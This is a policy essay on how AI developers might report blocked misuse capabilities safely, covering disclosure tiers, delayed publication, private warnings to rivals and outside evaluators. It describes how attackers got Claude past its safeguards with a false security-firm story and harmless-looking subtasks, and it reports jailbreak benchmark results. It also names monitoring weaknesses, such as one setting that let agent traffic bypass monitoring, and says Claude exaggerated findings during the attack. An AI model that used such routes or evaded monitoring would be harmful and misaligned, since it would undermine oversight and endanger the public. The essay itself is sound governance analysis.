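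More recent evidence comes from Project Glasswing, a programme through which Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, but the number that attackers exploited did not change. The share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the programme.

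Most of the fall came from flaws that attackers were already using when the firms disclosed them. Mosk thinks the firms were finding flaws before attackers could. But the share would also have fallen if attackers would never have used the additional flaws. Some attackers may also have moved to other firms' software, as outside researchers without access to the model did.

The study is still good evidence that many more disclosures need not lead to many more attacks. It applies best to flaws that the maker can repair, because these firms usually published a flaw together with its fix. Mosk could see when the firms released patches but not whether users installed them.

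### Two cases without a patch

Biologists and chemists seldom have a fix to publish alongside a dangerous finding. The bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012 was mainly about how much detail to publish. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the teams publish their general conclusions but leave out the mutations and methods that would let others repeat the work.

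Public-health laboratories wanted those details so they could look for the same mutations in wild viruses. But there was no working system for deciding who should receive them or keeping them secret. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the advisory board examined revised versions and changed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

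Nobody has publicly linked an attack to either paper. That is weak evidence that publication was safe, because few people could do the work and someone might still misuse it decades later. The benefits are also hard to measure, since a laboratory that recognises a dangerous strain early can't show what would have happened otherwise. The clearest lesson is that a way to share details privately should exist before a dispute begins. The board's first recommendation depended on one, and nobody had built it in time.

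In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they had used MegaSyn, a drug-design model, to search for poisons. Its 40,000 candidates included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the researchers' software predicted to be even more toxic. The team made none of them. They published the general method and the result, but not the list of molecules.

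Withholding the list kept specific candidates from people who could make a compound but not design one. It did less to stop a chemist who could run similar software on public toxicity data, and the researchers acknowledged that deleting the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to recreate them. The paper also showed other makers of drug-design software that they should control access to their models. No attack has been publicly traced to this paper either, but making and using a new nerve agent would require much more than its formula.

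### Reports of misuse that companies stopped

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

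The report described the method in general terms. The attackers told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm that was testing defences, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. It also said Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings and invented login details that did not work.

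Other attackers could learn from this that an AI agent can carry out much of an intrusion and that a false job description may get past its safeguards. Neither idea was new, but a successful example makes both more credible. Other AI companies could search their own records for the same pattern of small, rapid tasks. They probably needed the information more than attackers did, because a company that doesn't know about the pattern may leave the attackers' accounts open.

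Security teams outside the AI industry got less from the report. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, and others objected that it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that a company can search for to check whether the same attackers have entered its network. Beaumont also argued that the attackers had used standard techniques that existing products already detect. If he was right, defenders had less need for the indicators, but they also learned less from the report.

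Anthropic's notices to affected organisations partly answer the objection, since those organisations needed the information most. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to extort money from at least 17 organisations, and said it had shared technical indicators with the relevant authorities. It may have done so again in November. But private sharing doesn't help a victim that Anthropic failed to identify, and it doesn't let outsiders check who the attackers were or how much of the work Claude did. Publishing the indicators would have helped with both, although attackers can quickly replace an address once they know someone has found it.

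Reports like this are also selective. They cover only the misuse that a company caught and chose to describe, and they make the company look vigilant. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

### Does a report change the number of attempts?

No published study appears to have measured whether reporting a blocked capability or a jailbreak changes how many people try to misuse a model. The argument that a warning can point attackers towards a danger, known as an attention hazard, therefore still relies on cases such as al-Qaeda's memo.

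The closest research is about how people use jailbreaks. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that attempted jailbreaks in real chatbot conversations were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. The researchers suggest that academic papers may be the only source of truly complex attacks, and that a published breakthrough could spread rapidly. This is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing attempts before and after a publication.

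*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on the website JailbreakChat to estimate when each jailbreak became popular during 2023. It then simulated their daily use, assuming that novices choose jailbreaks in proportion to the votes each one received. The dates could help a later study, but the usage figures can't show whether publicity increases use, because the simulation assumes that it does.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates what happens after someone releases a universal jailbreak, which works for many different harmful requests. The release makes each attempt more likely to succeed, but the modellers fix the number of attempts in advance and spread their starting times evenly over the whole period. If news of a jailbreak also attracts new attackers, the simulation will underestimate the harm.

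An AI company could use its records of blocked requests to measure how publication affects harmful requests. Suppose it has blocked its model's help in several areas and plans to publish a short statement about each. An outside body could randomly choose which statements appear now and which appear three months later. Each week, the company would count the accounts that made harmful requests in each area and compare the areas with published statements to those without.

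If the count rose from 40 accounts a week to 60 in the published areas, and from 40 to 50 in the others, publication would have increased attempts by about 20% (60 ÷ 50 = 1.2). The company would have to use the same version of its filter throughout, because a better filter catches more requests and would make attempts appear to rise. Researchers could study jailbreaks in a similar way by choosing the publication date at random once the developer has fixed the flaw.

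Many of the additional requests would probably come from journalists, researchers and curious users. Reviewers who don't know the publication dates could try to separate these people from those who seem to intend harm. The company should also count how many requests succeed, since publicity about a jailbreak it has already fixed might lead to more attempts but fewer successes.

The company could ethically draw lots only for statements it already considered safe to publish, so the experiment would not cover the most dangerous ones. Serious attackers are also rare. An increase from two to four of them might matter more than a thousand curious users, but analysts could not distinguish the increase from chance. Several companies could reduce this problem by pooling their counts, which would also let them see whether one company's statement sends attackers to its rivals. The companies would still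 miss anyone who read the statement and then downloaded a model without a filter.

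## How can a blocked misuse capability be reported safely?

A developer that has blocked a dangerous capability must decide how to report it without knowing how many attackers the report will encourage. It can choose how much detail to give, whom to tell and in what order, and when. These choices depend on one another. A description that would be reckless to publish may be harmless in a private briefing, and a statement that would send attackers to a rival's unprotected model today may do little harm once the rival has added a filter.

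For the biological step, the developer could publish only that it had tested the model for biological risks. It could add that the risk was high before it installed safeguards and low afterwards. It could then name the field, the step, and finally the questions that drew out the help. Each addition would let outside experts check more of the claim, but by the end an attacker would have most of what the testers found.

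### What each reporting tier would reveal

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the contents of a biological safety test into three tiers. The Forum developed the scheme in discussions with experts and its member companies, and expects to revise it. Under the scheme, a developer should share information more widely only when there is high confidence that this won't create a hazard. The table applies the tiers to the biological step.

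| Tier | Who learns of it | What the Forum places there | What it would reveal about the biological step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research question, scientific field, general method, participants' expertise, models tested, main findings, limitations | People with modest training used the model on laboratory problems; the risk was high before safeguards and low after them |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, selected researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full threat model, detailed methods and analysis, techniques used to strengthen the model for the test | Which step it was, why an attacker would need it, and how much the model helped |
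| Private | The developer and others who need the information to protect the model | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets | Any jailbreak that still defeats the filter, and the test questions themselves |

The public tier includes the level of risk before and after safeguards. Those two ratings amount to a report of a blocked capability, because a reader who sees the risk fall from "high" to "low" knows that the safeguards lowered it. The Forum therefore considers such a statement generally publishable, except when a finding confirms a specific new biological threat. It would also let a developer keep the sub-field private if the results were worrying.

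The Forum also wants developers to publish one sample question from a test, without hazardous details such as the name of the virus. A specialist could judge from this whether the test measured laboratory skill or textbook knowledge. The experts disagreed about whether to publish model enhancements, techniques such as extra training or added tools that testers use to get the best performance from a model. Many were in favor, since a finding that a model can't help means little if nobody tried hard to make it help. The Forum found too little agreement to recommend this, but suggested that developers could publish the number of hours spent on enhancements.

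How much to reveal also depends on the result. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need the evidence to check the claim and attackers can learn little from it. If the model has the ability, the developer may publish only an overall level of risk. This is sensible for a single report, but attackers can compare reports. If a developer describes its virology tests in detail for five models and then publishes only the word "biology" for the sixth, attackers can guess that the sixth has the ability. The developer could avoid this by using the same format for every result, but it would then have to say less about its harmless results too.

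The Forum gives inconsistent advice on naming the tested model. It recommends naming any model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help with the problem, but it also advises against naming a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A publicly available model could have such a weakness, and the developer would then have to choose which recommendation to follow.

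For a specific vulnerability, the Forum would allow wider sharing after a repair or after a fixed period, such as 12 months. Waiting for a repair is better, because if a rival's model still has no filter after a year, the information is as useful to an attacker as it was at the start.

### What MLCommons published and withheld

MLCommons, a consortium that builds shared tests for AI systems, faced these choices for eight models at once. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) explains what was left out as well as what was found. The researchers selected 24 harmful requests in each of eleven hazard categories, from violent crime and indiscriminate weapons to defamation and breaches of privacy. They put these 264 requests to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and then tried again with the requests disguised by known jailbreak techniques.

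Under attack, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. It rose from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons and from 5.21% to 14.78% for child sexual exploitation. The share rose by an average of about 21 percentage points among the three smaller models, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than before. Maple and colleagues can't yet explain the decrease. The larger models may have detected the jailbreaks or failed to interpret the disguised requests, or the automated judge may have misclassified the answers.

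| Material | Decision |
|---|---|
| Names of the eight models, with an overall grade and the change under attack for each | Published |
| Scoring rules, the automated judge's error rates, and the classification of jailbreak types | Published |
| Results for each hazard category | Published only as an average across the eight models |
| Results for each type of jailbreak | Published only as an average across the eight models |
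| One model's results in a single hazard category or against a single type of jailbreak | Withheld |
| The specific jailbreaks, disguised requests, computer code and the judge's detailed settings | Withheld |

Approved auditors and researchers can examine the withheld evidence under controlled conditions. The original requests came from a public practice set of about 12,000, so the secrecy mainly hides how they were disguised. It is also meant to stop developers from training their models to pass this particular test.

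Maple and colleagues treated every publication as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, not the typical one. They asked six questions about each hazard:

- How severe would the harm be?
- How many people could it affect?
- Could anyone reverse it?
- Does the content have a lawful purpose?
- Do attackers mainly lack information, or do they lack materials?
- How sophisticated are the people likely to act on it?

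The worst outcomes from indiscriminate weapons would be catastrophic and hard to contain, and much of what attackers lack is specialised knowledge. MLCommons therefore expects never to publish results on these weapons in more detail than an average across all the models in a benchmark. An attacker could use individual scores to choose which model to download.

Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny because it is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. But child-safety experts advised that results for each model would be valuable to organisations that respond to this abuse, and MLCommons plans to publish them. It made a different decision here because somebody outside the AI companies had a use for the results. Asking defenders what they need was valuable, since the severity of the harm alone might have led MLCommons to withhold both sets of results.

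In this release, MLCommons withheld individual models' results in every category because it had agreed not to publish anything so sensitive without a margin of error, which it could not yet calculate. The 3.65% rate for weapons before the attacks corresponds to seven unsafe answers to 192 requests, 24 for each of eight models. With so few requests, one unsafe answer more or less would change a single model's rate by about four percentage points.

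The automated judge was a larger problem. When checked against human labels, it passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as harmful. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers across the whole benchmark, because at a rate of 37.9% it would have reported at least that share of all answers as unsafe, and it reported only 18.65%. But nobody knows what the rate was for any one model. A finding that a named model readily helps with weapons could therefore have been wrong, and publishing it could have sent attackers to that model or damaged its developer's reputation.

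Withholding these results probably slows attackers only a little. They can download all eight models and test them, and the published overall scores already show which ones weakened most under attack. Withholding does more to hinder people who lack the skill or patience to run their own tests. It also spares developers some embarrassment, and a Google DeepMind employee, whose employer's parent company made two of the models, co-wrote the paper. Independent auditors could settle whether this mattered, but the only review Maple and colleagues mention is an MLCommons member's review of the jailbreak code.

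MLCommons gave the developers 14 days' notice. They could use the time to check the results or prepare a response, but they could not fix copies people had already downloaded.

### Repair first, publish later

If a weakness can be fixed, a reporter can wait for the fix before publishing. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for sequences that encode toxins or come from certain pathogens. In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft began studying how AI might weaken this screening. They used open-source protein-design software to produce altered versions of dangerous proteins such as ricin. These had different sequences but might still work like the originals, and the screening tools could not reliably detect them.

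Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues describe the work in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025). They tested the screening tools in computer-based studies and developed patches that greatly improved detection of the altered proteins most likely to keep their function. Some of these proteins may still get through, and a computer's prediction that a protein will work is weaker evidence than a laboratory test.

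According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, a small group at a workshop first acknowledged the flaw, and the researchers then worked confidentially for ten months with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and others. They delayed public disclosure until suppliers had widely adopted the patches. Microsoft dates the preprint to December 2024, and the *Science* paper followed ten months later. By then, an attacker who learned of the method would have faced better screening at any supplier that had installed the patch. Microsoft claims the patch was adopted globally but doesn't say what share of suppliers installed it.

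The researchers consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Some wanted full openness so that others could reproduce the work, but some urged restraint. The researchers settled on tiered access, in which the general account is public and only approved people receive sensitive detail. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the data and code in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to critical software.

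A researcher who wants the sensitive material must give IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and approved applicants must sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Microsoft endowed the programme so that it could continue indefinitely. The arrangement also provides for releasing material when the risk subsides, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

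This kind of private channel was missing during the bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012. The Microsoft researchers had agreed on one before their paper appeared, and the editors of *Science* accepted it. Microsoft believes this was the first formal endorsement of tiered access by a leading journal. But a committee can turn away a capable researcher with an unusual background, and people bound by confidentiality can't explain in public why they think a result is wrong.

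AI models that search for software flaws, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, raise the same question of timing on a larger scale. If a developer claims that its model has found hundreds of serious flaws, but can't describe them until they are patched, outsiders have to trust the claim until then.

A cryptographic commitment can partly replace that trust. The developer writes its report of a flaw, adds a long random string, and runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. It publishes only the code. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the report. Without the random string, though, someone could guess the text of a short report and check whether it produced the same code. Once the flaw has a patch, the developer releases the file, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the report existed when the code was published, since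 changing even one letter would produce a different code.

A commitment shows when someone wrote a claim and that they have not altered it since. It doesn't show that the claim is true, and a developer could publish a hundred codes and later open only the ten most impressive reports. A numbered list, with a date by which the developer must open each report or explain why it remains closed, would prevent this. There may never be a safe date to publish the biological step, but the developer could open the file privately for a government evaluator, who could then confirm that the developer had not changed its results after an accident.

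### Whom to warn first

A developer that blocks a capability in its own model protects only its own users. For example, suppose the developer publishes a statement about the biological step, which prompts 20 extra attempts to get such help from an AI model (all figures here are invented). The developer's safeguards fail 1% of the time. A rival's model has the same ability, but the rival has never looked for it, and its safeguards fail 30% of the time.

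If all 20 attempts stay with the developer's model, the expected number of bypasses is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. If they all move to the rival's model, it is 20 × 0.30 = 6. If the developer first warns the rival privately, and the rival improves its filter until it fails only 5% of the time, the expected number falls to 20 × 0.05 = 1, even if every attempt moves.

| Share of the 20 attempts that move to the rival | Expected bypasses without a warning | Expected bypasses after a warning |
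|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A tenth | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| All | 6 | 1 |

Even when only a tenth of the attempts move to the unwarned rival, that rival accounts for 0.6 of the 0.78 bypasses. To judge the danger of its report, a developer therefore needs to know which other models have the ability and how well their developers have protected them, as well as how strong its own safeguards are.

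The warning has to come early enough for the rival to act on it. Suppose all 20 attempts go to the rival, spread evenly over the four weeks after publication, and the rival needs two weeks to improve its filter. If the developer sends the warning on the day it publishes, the first ten attempts meet the old filter and the next ten meet the new one, so the expected number of bypasses is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. If it sends the warning two weeks before publication, all 20 meet the new filter and the expected number falls to 1. Losing two weeks of publicity therefore prevents 2.5 bypasses on average.

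Staying silent may be worse than either option, because the rival's model probably attracts some dangerous requests already. If it receives 50 a month, its old filter lets through 15 and the improved one would let through 2.5. The private warning would then prevent 12.5 bypasses every month, while publishing after the warning would add at most one, from the 20 extra attempts. The developer should send the warning even if it decides never to publish.

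The example assumes that the rival believes the warning and can use it. Its engineers would not know what to block if the message mentioned only "a biological risk". They would need to know the step and probably some test questions, which the Frontier Model Forum assigns to its two restricted tiers. The Forum's members could share these details under their information-sharing agreement. A company may hesitate to help a competitor, but *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers share an interest in some safety information because an AI incident harms all of them.

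If the developer waited indefinitely, the rival could block publication by doing nothing. The developer could instead set a publication date, as software researchers do, and extend it only if the rival shows progress. On that date, the developer could still publish the general statement without naming the step. The expected number of bypasses would then be closer to 6 than to 1, and the developer would have to weigh that against whatever the public and other developers gain from knowing.

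Counting expected bypasses also gives each one equal weight, although one by a trained biologist could do more harm than thousands by curious users. MLCommons avoided this problem by considering the worst realistic harm, but that rule can give too much weight to unlikely harms, because almost any report about biological weapons could contribute to a catastrophe in some imaginable case. A developer could use the worst case to decide how much detail to withhold, and the expected number of bypasses to decide whom to warn and how long to wait.

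### Models that nobody can recall

Warning a rival has less benefit when attackers can use an open-weight model. Suppose five of the 20 people download a model that has the ability and remove its safeguards, while the other 15 go to the rival. Without a warning, the expected number who get the help they want is 5 + (15 × 0.30) = 9.5. With a warning, it is 5 + (15 × 0.05) = 5.75. Improving the rival's filter cannot bring the total below five.

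The developer of an open-weight model can train its next version differently, and companies that run the model on their own servers can add a filter. Neither step changes the copies on other people's computers, so delaying publication helps little unless somebody uses the time to prepare a different defence.

It is harder to establish how many such models could help with a biological step. In Maple and colleagues' test, open-weight models gave unsafe responses to 17.85% of the disguised requests about indiscriminate weapons, and the attackers needed only a single message. But an answer counted as unsafe if it either gave specific, usable help or treated the harmful act as acceptable, so one that agreed to help but offered nothing useful could count. The figure shows that the models' refusals were easy to defeat, but it doesn't establish that the models provided uplift.

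If an open-weight model has the ability, a developer can still reduce the harm by leaving the field and the step out of its statement. A vaguer statement should attract fewer people and give them less to search for. The developer can also warn organizations outside the AI industry. The protein-design tools in the *Science* paper were open-source, so nobody could take them back, and the researchers strengthened the screening at DNA suppliers instead. An attacker could still design an altered toxin but would have more trouble buying the DNA to make it.

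The same approach would work for the biological step if it required synthetic DNA or some other material that a few suppliers control. The developer could then brief those suppliers before publishing, even though it could do nothing about the downloaded model. The approach would not work if the model supplied only advice about equipment and materials that the attacker already had. In that case nobody could fix the problem before publication, and the developer would have to choose between a very general statement, a private report to officials who might prepare for an attack, and silence.

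Secrecy may also protect less when a model is open-weight, because attackers can test it as often as they like without a company watching for suspicious requests. The case for disclosure is strongest for people who could build another defence, because they have no reason to prepare for a danger they believe the filters have stopped.

### Who decides that a finding is too dangerous?

Reporting tiers and private warnings leave the decision about what to publish with whoever holds the finding. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that a committee review each restriction on publishing a finding, so that "too dangerous" can't become an excuse for hiding inconvenient results.

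Navaie gives the committee four levels of disclosure to choose from: full publication, publication with sensitive details removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Full secrecy isn't an option. Under delayed release, the researchers announce at once that they are withholding something and why, then publish it once the risk has fallen. He compares this to the pharmaceutical industry, where companies publish trial plans and records of side effects but not the recipe for the drug.

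The committee includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If the knowledge is proprietary, a company may use its own safety team instead of the outside expert, but it must still name an external reviewer when it claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk. Claims used to justify releasing a model require a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that review research on human subjects. The developer in the opening case would need such a body because it relies on its filter to justify the release.

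The committee must complete and sign a form with five parts. For the biological step, it might record:

1. **Threat:** people with modest training could use the test questions to get help from models without a filter.
2. **Likelihood and harm:** few people would try, but an attack could kill many.
3. **Possible mitigation:** removing the name of the step and the questions would protect most of the hazardous detail.
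4. **Level of disclosure:** the general result becomes public, and approved laboratories receive the rest.
5. **Review:** the committee will reconsider in six months, or sooner if other major developers add filters.

Any missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. Navaie puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold information, whereas the Frontier Model Forum puts it on whoever wants to share it more widely. The difference matters most when the evidence is poor. If nobody can say how likely misuse is, the Forum's rule favours keeping the detail private, while Navaie's committee would struggle to complete the second part of its form.

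A public log then records the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld, the date of the next review and the names of the committee's members. Anyone may object that the restriction is too broad or has outlasted its review date, or that the committee is not independent enough. A new committee hears the objection, and at least half its members must have had no part in the first decision.

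This would give outsiders much more information than they usually have. A critic who can't see the biological test could still notice that the company had chosen a friendly reviewer or let the review date pass. The committee members would also have their reputations at stake. But outsiders will find it hard to argue that a restriction is too broad without knowing what it covers, so the appeal depends on the second committee seeing the withheld material and having the expertise to judge it.

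Navaie thinks a log entry can reveal that a restriction exists without defeating it. This is true of a jailbreak, since attackers already know that jailbreaks exist, but an entry reading "virology test results withheld" may draw attention to a capability nobody suspected. The log could use broader categories, such as "biology", or group several entries and publish them every few months, though either change would give critics less information.

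The procedure has no record of use. Navaie tested a scoring system for research papers on eight published papers, but this did not test whether committees would make better decisions about dangerous findings. In his preliminary survey of ten AI alignment papers, which he coded alone, none cited an independent check of its central claim. If that is typical, the field would have to find many qualified reviewers willing to sign their names.

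A committee also meets only when someone wants to withhold a finding, so it would not stop the most optimistic of several laboratories from publishing alone. Navaie's form could help with this too, if laboratories agreed to complete it both before releasing a dangerous detail and before withholding one.

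## What do the public and civil society need to know?

A company that reports a blocked capability to the public can't choose who reads the report, but most readers have no use for the dangerous details. For example, someone checking whether a developer kept its promise to filter biological requests needs to know when the filter ran and on which products, but not which questions it blocks.

Outsiders use disclosures for at least five purposes. The table gives a suggested minimum level of detail for each, applied to the biological step.

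| Purpose | Least detail needed | For the biological step |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a safety claim | A precise claim, the method of testing, and the name of an independent group that saw the evidence | The risk was high before safeguards and low after them, and an outside biosecurity group confirmed both results |
| Comparing companies | The same measurement from each company, in the same form | Whether each company tested its model without safeguards, and how often its filter failed |
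| Preparing defences | The kind of attack that may become easier | Suppliers and health officials learn the step privately |
| Informing law | How common the problem is, and whether companies fix it voluntarily | How many developers found such an ability, and how many blocked it |
| Protecting affected people | Who was exposed, when, and what they should do | Nothing, unless somebody got past the filter and caused harm |

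The people preparing defences need to know the step, and there are few enough of them to brief in private. Other people don't need to know it if they trust whoever checked the claim.

The civil-society group Not For Private Gain (2026) used public information to assess whether OpenAI was keeping the safety commitments it made to attorneys general when it restructured. After the July attack on Hugging Face, the group asked how OpenAI had tested an unreleased model, whether anyone had supervised it, and how soon testing resumed. Critics can judge those decisions without seeing the code the agents used to break in.

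### What Anthropic discloses and redacts

Developers usually report a model's tests, risks and safeguards in a document called a system card. Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published Risk Reports, which assess the catastrophic risks from its models as a group. The first report's contents page lists one entry only as "Appendix redacted". It comes just before an appendix on the security of model weights, the files that make up a trained model, so readers may guess its subject but can't check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a version with five passages missing from the public one, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

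In its second report, on 14 August, Anthropic admitted a failure in its biological safeguards. It had introduced filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on conversations between its models and contractors. There were 133 million of these conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The admission was very useful to anyone checking Anthropic's claims, because it revealed a large exception to the filters. It gave attackers little, since the gap had closed about four months earlier.

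Anthropic withheld more about how it monitors its own AI agents. It acknowledged that monitoring missed some of their activity and that there were simple ways to disable it, but described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version. The company wanted to keep them out of search indexes and training data, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A model that learned about the weaknesses in training might use them to avoid monitoring. The blogger thought withholding them was reasonable, but still counted it as a gap in transparency.

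Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk, the danger from models that act against their developers' intentions, because of cyber incidents. The public version did reveal that these all happened where monitoring sampled 0.2% of activity. This disclosure shows readers how thin the monitoring was. It doesn't explain how to evade monitoring, although it does show where misbehaviour was likely to go unnoticed.

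According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page, the thresholds in its main safety policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, while a separate compliance framework covers cyber risk. Readers who want to know about AI help with cyberattacks therefore have to look beyond the main policy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found it odd to leave cyber risk out of the core threats, but acknowledged the argument that it is not catastrophic enough on its own.

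Both subjects appear in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which describes cases of misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. WDBO (2026) reported that Anthropic did not name the people behind the attempts at biological misuse. Anthropic did share intelligence from its cases with authorities and industry partners where it thought this appropriate. The public learned that such attempts occur, which is useful to legislators, and the authorities could pursue the people responsible.

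METR saw the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the scope of the redactions and whether the company's stated reasons for them were sound (METR, 2026). Anthropic's policy now requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, according to the brokerage site Webull. Critics can then ask about a redaction, but they still have to rely on METR for the answer.

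### Grading companies on openness

The public can't tell from one company's reports whether it is more open than its rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) compares nine developers using 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public material up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven AI researchers and governance experts graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

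| Company | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| Mistral | D- | F |

Every company except Meta scored higher on information sharing than it did overall. A company can be fairly open about poor safety practices, so a good grade for openness doesn't mean its models are safe.

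The grades are also a poor measure of how much a company reveals about its dangerous-capability tests. Only two of the ten indicators for information sharing directly concern risks and incidents. Five concern voluntary commitments, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much a missing test report lowered a company's grade. The evidence also predates the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's August report. The index is a good guide to which companies explain themselves at all, but readers can't use it to tell whether one company's biological filter works better than another's.

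### Testing what the public can't see

If a released model refuses to help an outsider with a dangerous step, the outsider can't tell whether the model is unable to help or its safeguards blocked the answer. To find out, someone has to test the model without its safeguards.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access for such testers:

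- **AL1:** Testers can put questions to the model and read its answers, but learn little else about it. This may be enough for a minor update.
- **AL2:** They can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words, and receive substantial information about it. This suits a model with much greater abilities than the last.
- **AL3:** They have full access to the model's internals, can train it further, and receive comprehensive information. This suits a dramatic advance, or a case where the decision to release the model depends on the results.

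Even testers who can only ask the model questions could detect the biological step if the developer gave them a version without refusals or filters. With deeper access, they could find abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal and would be less likely to overestimate the ones they find. Testers also need enough time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too short for a careful study of whether a model helps novices.

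This access is itself dangerous, because a tester could misuse an unprotected model, and a tester who has studied a filter knows how to get around it. The paper recommends controls that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and limits on what each tester can see. Some testers could also work through an interface that lets them examine a model's internals but not copy the model.

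### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a model doesn't show how its developer runs it. For example, a tester could have confirmed that Anthropic's filters on contractor conversations worked without discovering that they were switched off for some users. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside companies, with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents.

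METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed monitoring. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay for two days but needed six. They could not question the model involved, and had to delegate much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. Their work helped explain the attack, but it came after the harm, whereas the METR employee at Anthropic found weaknesses that the company could fix before they caused harm.

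What the public gains depends on what evaluators are allowed to publish. Charnock and colleagues set out four options, and the table shows how each would apply to a hypothetical assessment of the safeguards around the biological step.

| Publication | What the public might learn |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that an assessment took place |
| A statement that the review occurred | Evaluators spent three weeks examining the developer's biological safeguards |
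| A summary report | The filter works on the main product but not on two others, and the evaluators recommend extending it |
| A detailed report | How the evaluators tested the filter, how often it failed, what evidence supports their conclusions, and whether redactions affect them |

Publishing nothing about an evaluation protects secrets best, and may persuade reluctant companies to take part. Saying only that the evaluation took place could mislead people into thinking that the company had passed. A summary may be enough for legislators, but other evaluators need the detailed report to check the reasoning. Even that report could omit the biological step, because evaluators can give the filter's failure rate without revealing which questions get past it. If the gap in the filter remained, the evaluators should wait until it was fixed before naming the two unprotected products.

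Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The company could correct factual errors and remove sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. The evaluators would state whether anything removed mattered to their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that lets a company stop publication. This might attract more companies, but it would let them hide the worst results, leaving only a statement that a review took place.

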